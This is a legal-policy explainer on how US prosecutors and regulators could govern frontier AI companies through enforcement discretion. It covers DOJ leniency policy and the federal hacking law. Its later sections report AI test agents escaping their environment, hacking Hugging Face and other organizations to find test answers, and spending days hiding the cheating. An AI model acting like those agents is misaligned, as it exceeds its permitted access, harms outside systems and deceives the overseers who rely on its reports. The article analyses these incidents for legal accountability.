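# Prosecutorial discretion and enforcement priorities as a tool for governing frontier AI

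## What is prosecutorial discretion, and how can it govern AI without a new law?

Prosecutorial discretion is the power of a prosecutor or agency to decide whether, whom and how to charge when the law would allow a case. The best-known example in the United States is the Department of Justice (DOJ), which prosecutes federal crimes, but civil regulators routinely make the same kind of choice. Both explain their priorities in speeches, memos, guidelines and settlements, which companies read closely for signs of which violations the government will pursue and which it will probably let go.

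That lets the government influence an industry without asking Congress for a new statute. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and by extension the few companies that build them) is an obvious place to try it. Older laws against hacking, fraud and deception apply to AI companies as they do to everyone else. The question became practical in 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) entered computer systems that their operators had no permission to enter. Federal and state authorities had to decide how to respond under laws written with human hackers in mind.

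### Why enforcers have to choose

The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution*, a chapter of the department's internal handbook, the Justice Manual, is the fullest official account of federal discretion. It describes the prosecutor as having "wide latitude in determining when, whom, how, and even whether to prosecute". Legally, this discretion rests on the President's constitutional duty to see that the laws are "faithfully executed", which prosecutors carry out on the President's behalf. Courts have accepted this reasoning many times and seldom review a decision not to bring a case.

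The practical reason for prosecutorial discretion is that federal law covers far more offenses than federal investigators and prosecutors can handle, as DOJ acknowledges in the *Principles*. So the Attorney General sets national priorities from time to time, and each U.S. Attorney (the chief federal prosecutor for a district) sets local priorities within those.

A federal prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges first needs probable cause to believe that someone committed a federal offense. The admissible evidence must also be strong enough that a conviction is likely and would survive an appeal. Even then, the prosecutor should decline the case if it serves no substantial federal interest, if another jurisdiction can prosecute effectively, or if a non-criminal remedy would be adequate. Deciding whether there is a substantial federal interest takes the most judgment. DOJ lists nine considerations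 for this, including current enforcement priorities, the seriousness of the offense, the deterrent effect of prosecution and the person's willingness to cooperate. The list is open-ended and unweighted, so two conscientious prosecutors could disagree about the same case. DOJ accepts this, and its stated aim is "regularity without regimentation".

A declination is a prosecutor's decision not to pursue a case that DOJ could have investigated or charged. It is not a finding of innocence, and it does not change whether the conduct is lawful.

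### What the three agencies can bring

Of the three federal enforcers that matter most here, only DOJ can bring criminal charges and so seek prison terms. It also has civil powers. *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators*, a law-firm briefing for AI companies by Kambli, Nieves and Torchinsky, lists national security, antitrust, civil rights and fraud laws among the authorities DOJ could use against these companies.

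The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers and competition. Its main tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The FTC has no criminal jurisdiction but can refer cases to DOJ (Dynamis LLP, *Federal Trade Commission*). It can enforce the law in two ways (FTC, 2025). It can issue an administrative complaint, which is heard by an administrative law judge and then decided by the commissioners, whose decision can be appealed to a federal court. Or it can ask a federal court directly for an injunction.

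However, the FTC cannot collect a civil penalty for a first breach of Section 5 alone. It can seek penalties from a company that violates a final FTC order, knowingly breaks an FTC rule, or knowingly repeats a practice the FTC has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. A first case against an AI company is therefore likely to end in a set of obligations, with fines becoming a risk from the second violation.

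The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, it can seek monetary penalties, the surrender of ill-gotten gains, injunctions, and bans on serving as an officer or director of a public company. It can sue in federal court or start an administrative proceeding, and the commissioners must authorize either. It cannot jail anyone, but it can refer a matter to prosecutors.

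The FTC and the SEC can demand information from a company long before they accuse it of anything. The FTC can require written answers as well as existing documents, and SEC investigations often run for months or years. A company that the government never charges may still spend a good deal on lawyers.

None of this amounts to a power to approve a model before release. No federal statute requires a license for frontier models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary arrangement through which developers can give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The same section of the order rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

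Congress has considered going further. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would give the government that power and impose a duty of care on AI firms. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. After the election, Londono (2026) saw an appetite for heavy regulation among the new members, in a post for the libertarian Cato Institute titled *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Londono added that any bill would have to survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation. Until a bill becomes law, federal officials who want to constrain a frontier developer have to work mostly with the laws they already enforce.

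### Five instruments, from loosest to firmest

Officials can announce an enforcement choice in several forms, and the forms differ in how far they tie the government's hands.

Speeches and priority memos are the least binding. An enforcement priority is an announced choice to spend more (or less) investigative effort on one kind of violation. In the fourth section of the June order, for example, the President told the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the federal laws on identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, and mentioned AI agents by name. The order sets no number of cases, budget or deadline for this, so an Attorney General could comply fully by bringing two cases or two hundred. Under a closing clause, the order gives no one an enforceable right.

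Charging guidelines go further because they instruct the people who make the decisions. The *Principles* are the general set. Each U.S. Attorney's office should have procedures for following them, a serious and unjustified departure can lead to discipline, and a U.S. Attorney who wants to depart from them as a regular practice needs the Deputy Attorney General's approval. The guidelines are enforced only internally. A defendant who shows that a prosecutor ignored them gains nothing in court, because the Department of Justice disclaims any right "enforceable at law" and instructs its lawyers to oppose attempts to litigate the issue.

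Declination and leniency policies state an outcome in advance. On 10 March 2026, the Department of Justice (DOJ) released its first department-wide leniency policy for corporate crime, which excludes antitrust. Under the policy, DOJ will decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct before the government learns of it (voluntary self-disclosure), cooperates, and repairs the damage in good time, unless there are certain aggravating circumstances. "Will decline" commits DOJ more firmly than guidance on what prosecutors "should weigh". According to the law firm Davis Polk, such a declination comes with no penalties and no monitor (an outside overseer who checks on the company afterward).

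In a policy statement, an agency says how it reads a law and means to enforce it. Unlike a rule, the statement does not bind the public. To make a rule under Section 5, the FTC must have reason to believe that a practice is prevalent and must offer hearings with some cross-examination, but it can then seek civil penalties from anyone who knowingly breaks the rule. A policy statement requires neither step and does not give the FTC access to those penalties. It can still last for decades, as the FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception has. Under that statement, which the FTC still uses to define deception, a company deceives when something it says, leaves out or does would probably mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters to the consumer's decision. Kambli and colleagues report that on 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a new statement about AI companies that manipulate how their systems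 behave, contrary to what consumers reasonably expect about objectivity and accuracy.

(One could argue for putting policy statements below leniency policies. A leniency policy promises a definite result, and a policy statement promises only a reading of the law. On the other side, the reading applies to every company, including those with nothing to confess.)

A negotiated resolution with a single company is the firmest of the five. At the FTC this is a consent order, a settlement that binds the company's future conduct. The company signs without admitting liability and gives up its right to judicial review. The FTC normally takes public comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final. Once it is final, each violation exposes the company to a civil penalty. DOJ's version is a non-prosecution or deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors withhold or suspend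 charges while the company meets agreed conditions. The March policy sets standard terms even for these. A&O Shearman, another law firm, says that a company that cooperates fully but reports too late for its disclosure to count as voluntary usually gets a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, with no monitor and a penalty cut of 50 to 75 percent. A company can hold the government to a signed agreement, but its competitors cannot.

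### A written promise not to prosecute

A short memo about drones shows how officials put a declination policy together. In the summer of 2026 police forces wanted to detect drones over crowded events. Some detection methods pick up the radio signals between a drone and its operator, but two federal surveillance laws, the Wiretap Act and the Pen/Trap Statute, restrict intercepting and recording such signals. In December 2025 Congress had exempted state and local officers who complete a federal training course. The course started late. By 1 July, with the soccer World Cup already under way, it had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026).

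The acting Attorney General filled the gap on 12 June with a memo to all federal prosecutors, the Department of Justice's *Charging Policy Concerning Defensive Actions Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). It runs to barely more than a page, and it has the parts that any such policy needs:

- Covered persons: people working for or with a state, local, tribal or territorial police or correctional agency whose duties include protecting people, facilities or assets.
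- Covered conduct: detecting, identifying, monitoring or tracking a drone, and only where a trained officer could lawfully have done the same thing. Jamming a drone or seizing control of it falls outside.
- End date: conduct before 1 December 2026. The date attaches to the conduct and not to the charge, so a prosecutor who opens a file in 2027 about something an officer did in July should still leave it alone.

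Prosecutors "should not prosecute or seek penalties" against these people for these acts under the two surveillance laws or the penalty clause of the new drone statute. The acting Attorney General cited the delay in training, the safety of the crowds, and the complexity of the statutes, which may have deterred officers from taking legal actions.

The memo did not change the statutes. An untrained officer who intercepted a drone's signals in July may well have broken federal law, and DOJ had only said in advance that it would not act on it. In late November, DOJ's Office of Legal Counsel issued a legal opinion. Wilkinson (2026), in *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement*, reports that the office concluded that radar, acoustic, infrared and radiofrequency detection tools, with a few exceptions, do not violate the two laws in the first place.

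The June memo could change behavior without a single case. If a police chief had asked the city's lawyer on 11 June whether the department could switch on a drone detector at a match, a careful lawyer would have had to answer that doing so might be a federal crime. On 13 June, the lawyer could have pointed to the memo, and the department would have switched the detector on. Any effect the memo had came through conversations like that one, which leave no court record and are hard to count.

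Threats of enforcement can work the same way. Kambli and colleagues cite the June executive order and the FTC's proposal in urging AI companies to check whether their public claims about accuracy and safety match their internal testing before any subpoena arrives. Their firm sells help with this, so they have an incentive to overstate the urgency. Still, a company that takes the advice has changed its behavior because of an enforcement signal, without any agency opening an investigation into it.

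### The arithmetic of deterrence

Economists since Gary Becker in the 1960s have described this effect with a simple formula:

expected penalty = probability of being caught and sanctioned × size of the sanction

Suppose a company can gain $3 million by skipping a safety check that the law requires. Violators have a 2 percent chance of being caught and sanctioned, and the sanction is $100 million. The expected penalty is 0.02 × $100 million, or $2 million, which is less than the gain, so a company that considers only money would skip the check.

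If the Attorney General now makes this kind of violation a priority and moves investigators onto it, and the probability rises to 5 percent, the expected penalty becomes $5 million. Skipping the check no longer pays, even though the statute and the fine haven't changed. A priority memo changes the first factor, the probability. The SEC tells investors in a bulletin that its enforcement staff may be more likely to open an investigation when the subject is a designated priority. With a fixed budget, investigators who move onto one problem leave another, and the probability there falls.

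A leniency policy reduces the second factor, the size of the sanction, for companies that come forward. Suppose the company skipped the check and its own lawyers have just found out. If it stays silent, it faces the same expected penalty of $5 million. If it discloses and earns a declination, there is no penalty, and it pays perhaps $4 million for the investigation and repairs, so disclosure is cheaper. But if the probability drops back to 2 percent, the expected penalty for silence is only $2 million, and the company keeps quiet. Leniency draws out confessions only when the company thinks the government might find out anyway, so enforcers tend to want both instruments.

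Leniency also weakens deterrence, because a company that knows it can confess later expects to lose $4 million from a violation instead of $5 million. DOJ limits this effect by reserving the right to prosecute if the misconduct was pervasive or egregious or the company is a repeat offender. The policy also covers only companies, as A&O Shearman notes, so an executive who ordered the violation can still be prosecuted, and the company's own disclosure may supply the evidence.

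Real companies do not know these probabilities and guess them from speeches, memos and recent cases. The formula also assumes that the company can pay the sanction, which it cannot do if the harm exceeds its total assets.

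## How do Justice Department charging and leniency policies reach AI companies?

Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, a company is criminally liable if even a single employee broke federal law within the scope of the job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. Courts have applied the doctrine very broadly in the leading cases, which are collected in the Justice Department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, the corporate chapter of the Justice Manual. In *Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), the company argued that the employee responsible had acted out of personal ambition. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that the employee's advancement depended on the company doing well, so the employee had acted partly for the company.

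A written rule against the conduct is not enough to clear a company. In 1972 another appeals court held that Hilton Hotels could not rely on its general instructions unless it had enforced them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". If an engineer at an AI laboratory broke into a password-protected database to collect training data, against a policy that the whole staff had signed, the laboratory would probably be guilty too under these cases. Collecting data is the engineer's job, and the data benefits the laboratory.

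The doctrine helps prosecutors less when software breaks into a computer system. Lawyers call the people who act for a company its "agents", but an AI agent is not one of them, because in DOJ's account a corporation acts only through natural persons. If an AI agent, without instructions to do so, entered a system that the agent's operator had no permission to enter (an "agent incident"), prosecutors would still need an employee whose conduct and state of mind amounted to a crime. Whether they could find one is a hard question under the hacking laws.

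When an employee commits a crime, the law makes little distinction between a company that tolerated it and one that had a single bad employee. Prosecutors make that distinction when they decide whether to charge the company, and DOJ has no presumption for or against indicting.

### The eleven factors

DOJ tells prosecutors to start with the tests they would apply to any defendant, such as the strength of the evidence, and then to weigh eleven factors for companies. Four concern the offense: how serious it was (including the risk to the public), how pervasive the wrongdoing was, the company's past misconduct, and the interests of victims. Another four concern the company's conduct: its cooperation, its compliance program, whether it disclosed the wrongdoing voluntarily and in time, and what it did to repair the damage. The last three are the harm that charging the company would do to shareholders,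 employees and the public, whether civil remedies would be enough, and whether charging the individuals responsible would be enough.

The list of factors is open-ended, like the one for individuals, and a single factor can decide a case. For example, a grave enough offense can justify charges regardless of the other ten. In judging how pervasive the misconduct was, DOJ gives the most weight to what management did. It advises against charging a company with a robust compliance program over "the single isolated act of a rogue employee", but even minor misconduct may justify charges if senior managers condoned it.

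Two of the factors probably favor a frontier AI company. A convicted company can lose its government contracts, and thousands of businesses may depend on its models, so its lawyers have good grounds to argue that a conviction would harm innocent parties. They will also argue that a civil regulator could handle the matter. That argument is weaker when the regulator is the FTC, which cannot collect a civil penalty for a first breach of Section 5, so a prosecutor could reasonably doubt that its remedy is adequate.

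Past misconduct could count against the same company. DOJ gives the most weight to recent U.S. criminal resolutions and to earlier conduct that resembles the new case or took place under the same managers. It disfavors giving a company a second non-prosecution or deferred prosecution agreement, and prosecutors need written approval from the responsible U.S. Attorney or Assistant Attorney General to offer one. AI labs tend to build new models with the same tools and teams as the old ones, so if one incident leads to an agreement, prosecutors are likely to see the next as a repeat.

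DOJ also predicts in the corporate chapter that when prosecutors charge a company with misconduct common in its industry, the other companies will probably take "immediate remedial steps". Absent exceptional circumstances, DOJ publishes its agreements with companies, which should include a statement of facts and the department's reasons. An agreement with one AI laboratory would therefore show the others what prosecutors objected to and what they gave credit for.

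### The compliance questions about AI

A compliance program is the set of internal rules, training and checks a company uses to try to keep its staff within the law. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) is the Criminal Division's guide to judging these programs. Since September 2024, its section on risk assessment has included about a dozen questions on AI.

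Prosecutors ask how the company assesses the effect of AI on its ability to comply with criminal laws, whether its wider risk management includes AI risks, and how it limits unintended consequences and reckless misuse, including misuse by insiders. On human oversight, they ask who is accountable for the use of AI, how the company enforces that accountability, and what baseline of human decision-making it uses to assess the system. They also ask whether the company monitors the system for reliability and lawful use, and whether controls confine it to its intended purposes.

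DOJ wrote these questions with ordinary businesses in mind, such as a bank that screens payments with a model, but they fit an AI developer with little adjustment. Suppose a laboratory let an agent run over a weekend on a security exercise and the agent reached systems outside it. A prosecutor using the 2024 questions would ask whether anyone had estimated that risk beforehand, what confined the agent to the exercise, and who was watching and had the authority to stop it. The human baseline is clear here, since a human security tester would have needed the owner's permission for every system touched.

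Under the guide, prosecutors also ask how a company measures the accuracy, precision and recall of the data models its compliance staff use, a question many AI laboratories could answer with numbers. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that set off an alert. If agents broke the rules in 100 sessions and a monitor raised 50 alerts, of which 40 were real, precision would be 80 percent and recall 40 percent. A company that reported only precision would look much safer than it was, because its monitor missed 60 of the 100 violations.

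Prosecutors also consider whether a company spends much more on technology to find business than to detect risk. Bondi, Darden and colleagues (2026) warn in *DOJ's Fraud Division Announces Its Priorities*, a client alert from the law firm Paul Hastings, that DOJ could criticize a company that uses AI heavily in its business but gives its compliance staff none. An AI laboratory that monitored its agents by hand would be vulnerable to this criticism.

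The AI questions date from the previous administration but remain in place. In January 2026 DOJ updated the Justice Manual's section on compliance programs, which still refers prosecutors to the guide, although it cites the 2023 edition. *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, 2026) treated the questions in March as DOJ's current expectations. In August Bondi and colleagues were still advising clients from the 2024 edition, but they added that it "remains to be seen" whether DOJ's new fraud division will use the Criminal Division's guide.

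A more important limit is that prosecutors ask these questions only after opening a criminal investigation. They assess the program as it was at the time of the offense and as it is when they decide on charges. No company has to file answers, and no DOJ official inspects a laboratory's controls in advance, so a developer that is never investigated can ignore the list. The questions are also about compliance with criminal law, so a company could have good answers to all of them and still release a model that is dangerous in ways no criminal statute covers.

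### The leniency policy of March 2026

An AI company's lawyers would also consult the department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy of 10 March 2026. *The Disclosure Calculus* (2026) traces it to a 2016 pilot program for foreign bribery cases. The Criminal Division developed the idea, most recently in May 2025, while other DOJ offices had their own policies. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced one on 24 February 2026, which the department-wide policy apparently replaced two weeks later, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The change matters to an AI company because the same terms now apply whether an agent incident goes to the Criminal Division, a U.S. Attorney or, if the server held sensitive material, the National Security Division.

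A declination depends on voluntary disclosure, full cooperation, timely repair of the damage, and the absence of aggravating circumstances. DOJ defines each of these conditions narrowly.

JD Supra's *Department of Justice Releases Nationwide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that a disclosure counts as voluntary only if the company makes it promptly and in good faith to the right part of DOJ. The misconduct must be unknown to DOJ, and the company must have had no existing duty to disclose it. The disclosure must also come before there is an imminent threat that the government will find out. The policy is modeled on the Justice Department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* of May 2025, which puts the burden of proving promptness on the company. DOJ wants companies to report potential wrongdoing even before they finish their own investigations.

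To cooperate fully, a company must hand over every relevant fact that legal privilege does not protect, including facts about everyone involved, however senior. It starts with no credit and has to earn it. To repair the damage, it has to analyze the root causes, build an effective compliance program, keep its records and discipline the people responsible, including supervisors who failed in their oversight.

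The aggravating circumstances are a serious offense, egregious or pervasive misconduct, severe harm, and a criminal record. Under the 2025 policy, the record counted only if the company had resolved a criminal case over similar misconduct within the previous five years. Paul Weiss points out that prosecutors can now hold similar past misconduct against a company no matter how long ago it resolved the case. Prosecutors may still recommend a declination after weighing these circumstances against the company's disclosure, cooperation and remediation.

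A company that does not receive a declination may fall into what lawyers call the "near miss" track. This track covers companies that reported in good faith but too late or in the wrong way, and companies that did everything right but had aggravating circumstances. The table shows what each track would cost a company whose fine would start at $40 million under the federal sentencing guidelines.

| Track | Who qualifies | Form | Outside monitor | Fine |
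|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declination | Meets all four conditions | No charge | None | None |
| Near miss | Cooperated and repaired the damage, but reported imperfectly or had aggravating circumstances | Usually a non-prosecution agreement of under three years | None | $10–20 million (50 to 75% off) |
| Everything else | For example, never came forward | Prosecutor's choice | Prosecutor's choice | Prosecutor's choice; at least $20 million if the 2025 cap of 50% off still guides them |

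According to the Justice Department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, a web page updated in July, a company must give up whatever it gained from the crime and compensate the victims even if prosecutors decline to charge it.

The policy does not cover antitrust crimes, which remain under the Antitrust Division's own leniency program. That program is stricter in that only the first company to come forward can use it, but more generous in that it can protect employees as well as the company. DOJ's general rule is that a deal with a company should not protect individuals except in extraordinary circumstances.

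Bondi and colleagues note that DOJ's National Security Division had issued its first corporate declination under the new policy by late June.

### A laboratory finds out what its agent did

Suppose an AI company's security team discovers that one of its agents left a test environment four days earlier and copied files from another company's server. The general counsel has to decide whether to use the Justice Department's leniency policy.

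There may be nothing to disclose. The policy offers leniency for criminal conduct, and the break-in may not have been a crime if no employee intended it or knew of it. But the logs might show that an engineer switched off the network restrictions to make the test run faster, or that a manager saw a warning on Friday and let the agent carry on. Somebody may also have started deleting logs on Monday morning. Any of these would give a prosecutor human conduct to examine, and deleting the logs could be a crime even if the break-in was not.

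A laboratory that is confident no crime occurred has a reason to stay outside the policy. Under the 2025 version, the Criminal Division made all its declinations public, so the laboratory would be publicly tied to "criminal conduct" that it believes never happened. Paul Weiss notes that the 2026 policy leaves prosecutors free to decline cases outside its framework. The general counsel could therefore describe the incident to DOJ without conceding misconduct and hope for an ordinary decision not to prosecute. But if the logs later pointed to a crime, the laboratory would have to argue that this guarded first account was a proper disclosure.

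If the laboratory discloses, it should report to a part of DOJ that prosecutes crimes. A good-faith report to one DOJ component now counts even if another takes over the case, so picking the wrong one does little harm. Telling only the victim or publishing a blog post does not qualify as voluntary self-disclosure. Paul Weiss says that reports only to a regulator or a state government generally do not qualify either, although Beveridge & Diamond's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* reads the policy as allowing case-by-case exceptions.

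Under the 2025 wording, a laboratory's disclosure to DOJ was still voluntary if a state law or contract already required it to report the incident to someone other than DOJ, because only a duty to tell DOJ itself counted against the company. The corporate chapter of the Justice Manual is less clear. It excludes companies with a preexisting obligation to disclose under a regulation or contract, but does not say to whom. A careful lawyer would tell DOJ first, or at least on the same day.

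Timing is the hardest condition to meet, as a case from July shows. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. It did not yet know whose agent it was. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had already gone to law enforcement by then. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agent was its own. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed what its agent had done only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and somebody had alerted the FBI.

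The FBI is part of DOJ, so if the Reuters timeline is right, DOJ knew about the break-in before OpenAI did, and OpenAI could not have met the policy's timing conditions however quickly it moved. Its lawyers could have replied that the FBI knew of an intrusion but not of any misconduct by OpenAI, since nobody had yet traced the agent. That is a fair reading of "previously unknown to DOJ", but it doesn't help much with the requirement that the company report before an imminent threat of investigation. A company in that position would more likely be a near miss and, if there had been a crime, could expect a non-prosecution agreement and a reduced fine.

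When an AI agent causes an incident, DOJ will often hear from the victim before it hears from the developer. In a bribery case, the kind for which DOJ first designed the program, everyone who knows about the crime wants to hide it, so a company that finds it can usually get to DOJ first. A break-in has a victim with its own logs and good reason to call the police, and the victim may know before the developer does unless the developer is watching its agents closely. The policy therefore gives developers an incentive to monitor their agents in real time, although DOJ did not write it for that purpose.

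(The same fact changes the arithmetic of staying silent. A company that expects the victim to trace the agent within weeks faces a high probability of being caught, and disclosure looks better even at near-miss prices.)

Past cases suggest that DOJ can be more forgiving about timing than its definitions imply. Gaskin (2026), in *What the Enforcement Record Says About 'Timely' Disclosure*, examined nine enforcement cases in which companies received credit for timely disclosure and found that only two gave a measurable time window. In several of the others, a whistleblower, a news report or a parallel investigation had revealed the misconduct before the company did. A laboratory that isn't the first to disclose may therefore still receive credit, but no lawyer can tell it how many days it has.

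The only fixed deadline for self-reporting applies when an employee blows the whistle. If an engineer reports the incident to the laboratory's management on 1 September and also goes to DOJ, the laboratory can still earn a declination by reporting as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days of the internal report (by 30 December). This exception applies even if the engineer went to DOJ first. Without it, an employee's report to DOJ could prevent the company from earning a declination.

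If the laboratory committed a crime, a declination removes the threat of prosecution. An agent that copied some files by accident probably earned the laboratory nothing, so the laboratory would have little profit to give up and would mainly pay the victim's cleanup costs. If the laboratory committed no crime, it gains mostly goodwill and an earlier end to the uncertainty. Under the 2026 policy, prosecutors should tell companies as soon as practicable whether they are eligible.

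Disclosure also has drawbacks for the laboratory. Even if the Justice Department declines to prosecute, the victim can still sue and states can still bring their own cases. The laboratory must name every employee involved. Those employees can still be prosecuted, and they may include the executives who have to approve the disclosure. Engineers who learn that their incident notes could go to a prosecutor may also write less candid ones, which would hurt safety research.

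Remediation could also be difficult. When a salesperson pays a bribe, a root-cause analysis can usually find the pressure or missing control behind it. A laboratory may reconstruct every command its agent ran and still not know why training produced a model that would run them. It could tighten the restrictions, discipline whoever loosened them, keep the logs and improve its monitoring. Prosecutors would have to decide whether those steps were enough when nobody could explain the model's behavior, and DOJ's definition of remediation does not address that question.

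### What DOJ has put first

In April 2026 DOJ created a National Fraud Enforcement Division, which took over the tax section and two fraud units from the Criminal Division, according to Ropes & Gray's *DOJ's New National Fraud Enforcement Division Signals Where It Will Focus* (2026). The new division's head announced its priorities on 13 August. *The Fraud Division's Enforcement Priorities* (McDonald, 2026) lists five: fraud on the public purse, health care fraud, tax crime, trade fraud and corporate misconduct.

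McDonald does not mention AI or AI companies, but lists technology among the sectors that fraudsters exploit, notes that fraud schemes have grown more complex with technological innovation, and promises the division's prosecutors cutting-edge tools. An AI company could still come within the priorities in the same way as any other contractor or supplier, for example by selling a federal agency a system that it knows does not work as described, or by deceptively marketing an unsafe health product. On corporate misconduct, McDonald repeats the March policy's promise to reward companies that disclose, cooperate and repair the damage.

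The memo may matter more to AI companies through its effect on DOJ's staffing. McDonald expected about 500 lawyers and staff by 24 August, with DOJ moving "substantial resources" from its other components, and plans to keep growing for two years. None of the three units that moved in April handles computer crime. If some of the later transfers come from offices that do, prosecutors could become less likely to look closely at an agent incident, even though the President ordered the Attorney General in June to make AI-assisted hacking a priority.

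DOJ has been more direct about AI in antitrust. In June, Glad, the Antitrust Division's head of criminal enforcement, gave a speech titled *Old Crime, New Code* at a conference in San Francisco. Glad warned that competitors could face criminal charges if they feed confidential data into the same pricing model, including a large language model, and each knows that it will shape the other's prices. Glad said this was not a preview of a charging theory, but also told the companies' lawyers that "The model did it" would not count as compliance.

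## Can a developer be prosecuted when its AI agents hack?

AI companies probably cannot be prosecuted under the federal hacking law for the break-ins they disclosed in the summer of 2026, unless investigators find something the companies left out of their accounts. That law punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission, and no public evidence shows that anyone at these companies intended their agents to do so. Prosecutors would have a much better case against a company whose staff saw an agent inside someone else's system and left it running. Some lawyers also think the companies can no longer claim ignorance, because the incidents keep happening.

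### What the companies disclosed

In early July OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models, with some of their safeguards turned down, in an environment that was almost cut off from the internet. The models escaped on 9 July, and two days later they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

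According to KQED, OpenAI said the models were looking for the answers to the test and reasoned that Hugging Face might have them. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Painter also said that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating.

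OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own security tests. It found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations, at least two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an outside testing firm, Irregular, had given them access because of a "misunderstanding". According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), Anthropic said that only the latest model it tested stopped when it recognized that it was attacking a real company, and that even this model went further than Anthropic would have wanted.

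Meta then disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and hacked another company, and Google made a similar disclosure, according to Tucker's (2026) Associated Press report, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. In late September, CBS News published *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

The companies have described all of this as an accidental by-product of testing. Most of the public record comes from them, and at least one government disputes part of it. In a civil suit announced in November, California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the July attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

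### Whether the June order covers a developer

The President's executive order of 2 June made AI-assisted hacking a priority for the Attorney General. Section 4 applies to "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization" and to anyone who uses AI during such a break-in to further another crime. One of its examples is "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" that somebody later uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

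OpenAI used AI, but in ordinary English "utilizes AI to" and "employing AI agents to" describe a purpose. A roofer whose crowbar slides off the roof and breaks a window has not used it to break the window, as a burglar would. The heading of section 4, "Protection Against Criminal Actors", also suggests that the White House had deliberate criminals in mind. It was probably not thinking about runaway test agents, because, as Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, the text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, seven weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

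The example about agents also fits badly, because OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and cheating on a company's internal test is not a crime.

A prosecutor who wanted a wider reading could point to another of the section's examples, "breaching any public or private information technology system", which does not mention purpose. But the choice of reading matters less than it seems to, because the words "illegally" and "unlawfully" limit the order to conduct that a statute already forbids, and a President cannot create a crime by executive order. The hacking statute was the same in May as in July, and the order only made prosecutors more likely to use it. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they warn that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago".

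### What the hacking law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, applies to a "person", which includes companies and other legal entities. Nothing in the definition suggests that software counts, so a case against a developer has to rest on what an employee did and thought.

Unauthorized access is the easy part to prove, because Hugging Face never gave OpenAI permission to enter its internal systems. The law covers any "protected computer", which includes every computer used in or affecting interstate commerce and so, in practice, almost every computer on the internet.

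The difficulty is the state of mind the crime requires, which lawyers call *mens rea*. The Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on for their criminal laws, ranks four such states. People act purposely when they want a result, knowingly when they are practically certain of it, recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when they should have seen the risk but did not. Congress used its own terms in the CFAA without defining them, but the ranking is a good guide to how they differ.

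The four offenses below most closely fit an agent incident. The prison terms are for an individual's first offense, since a company cannot be imprisoned.

| Offense | State of mind about getting in | State of mind about the result | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentional | None needed | 1 year; 5 years if, for example, the motive was commercial or the information was worth over $5,000 |
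| Damage by sending code, (a)(5)(A) | No access needed, but the person must knowingly send a program or command | Intentional damage | 10 years if it caused a serious harm, such as losses of $5,000; more for serious injury or death; otherwise 1 year |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional | Reckless | 5 years if it caused a serious harm; otherwise 1 year |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional | None needed | 1 year |

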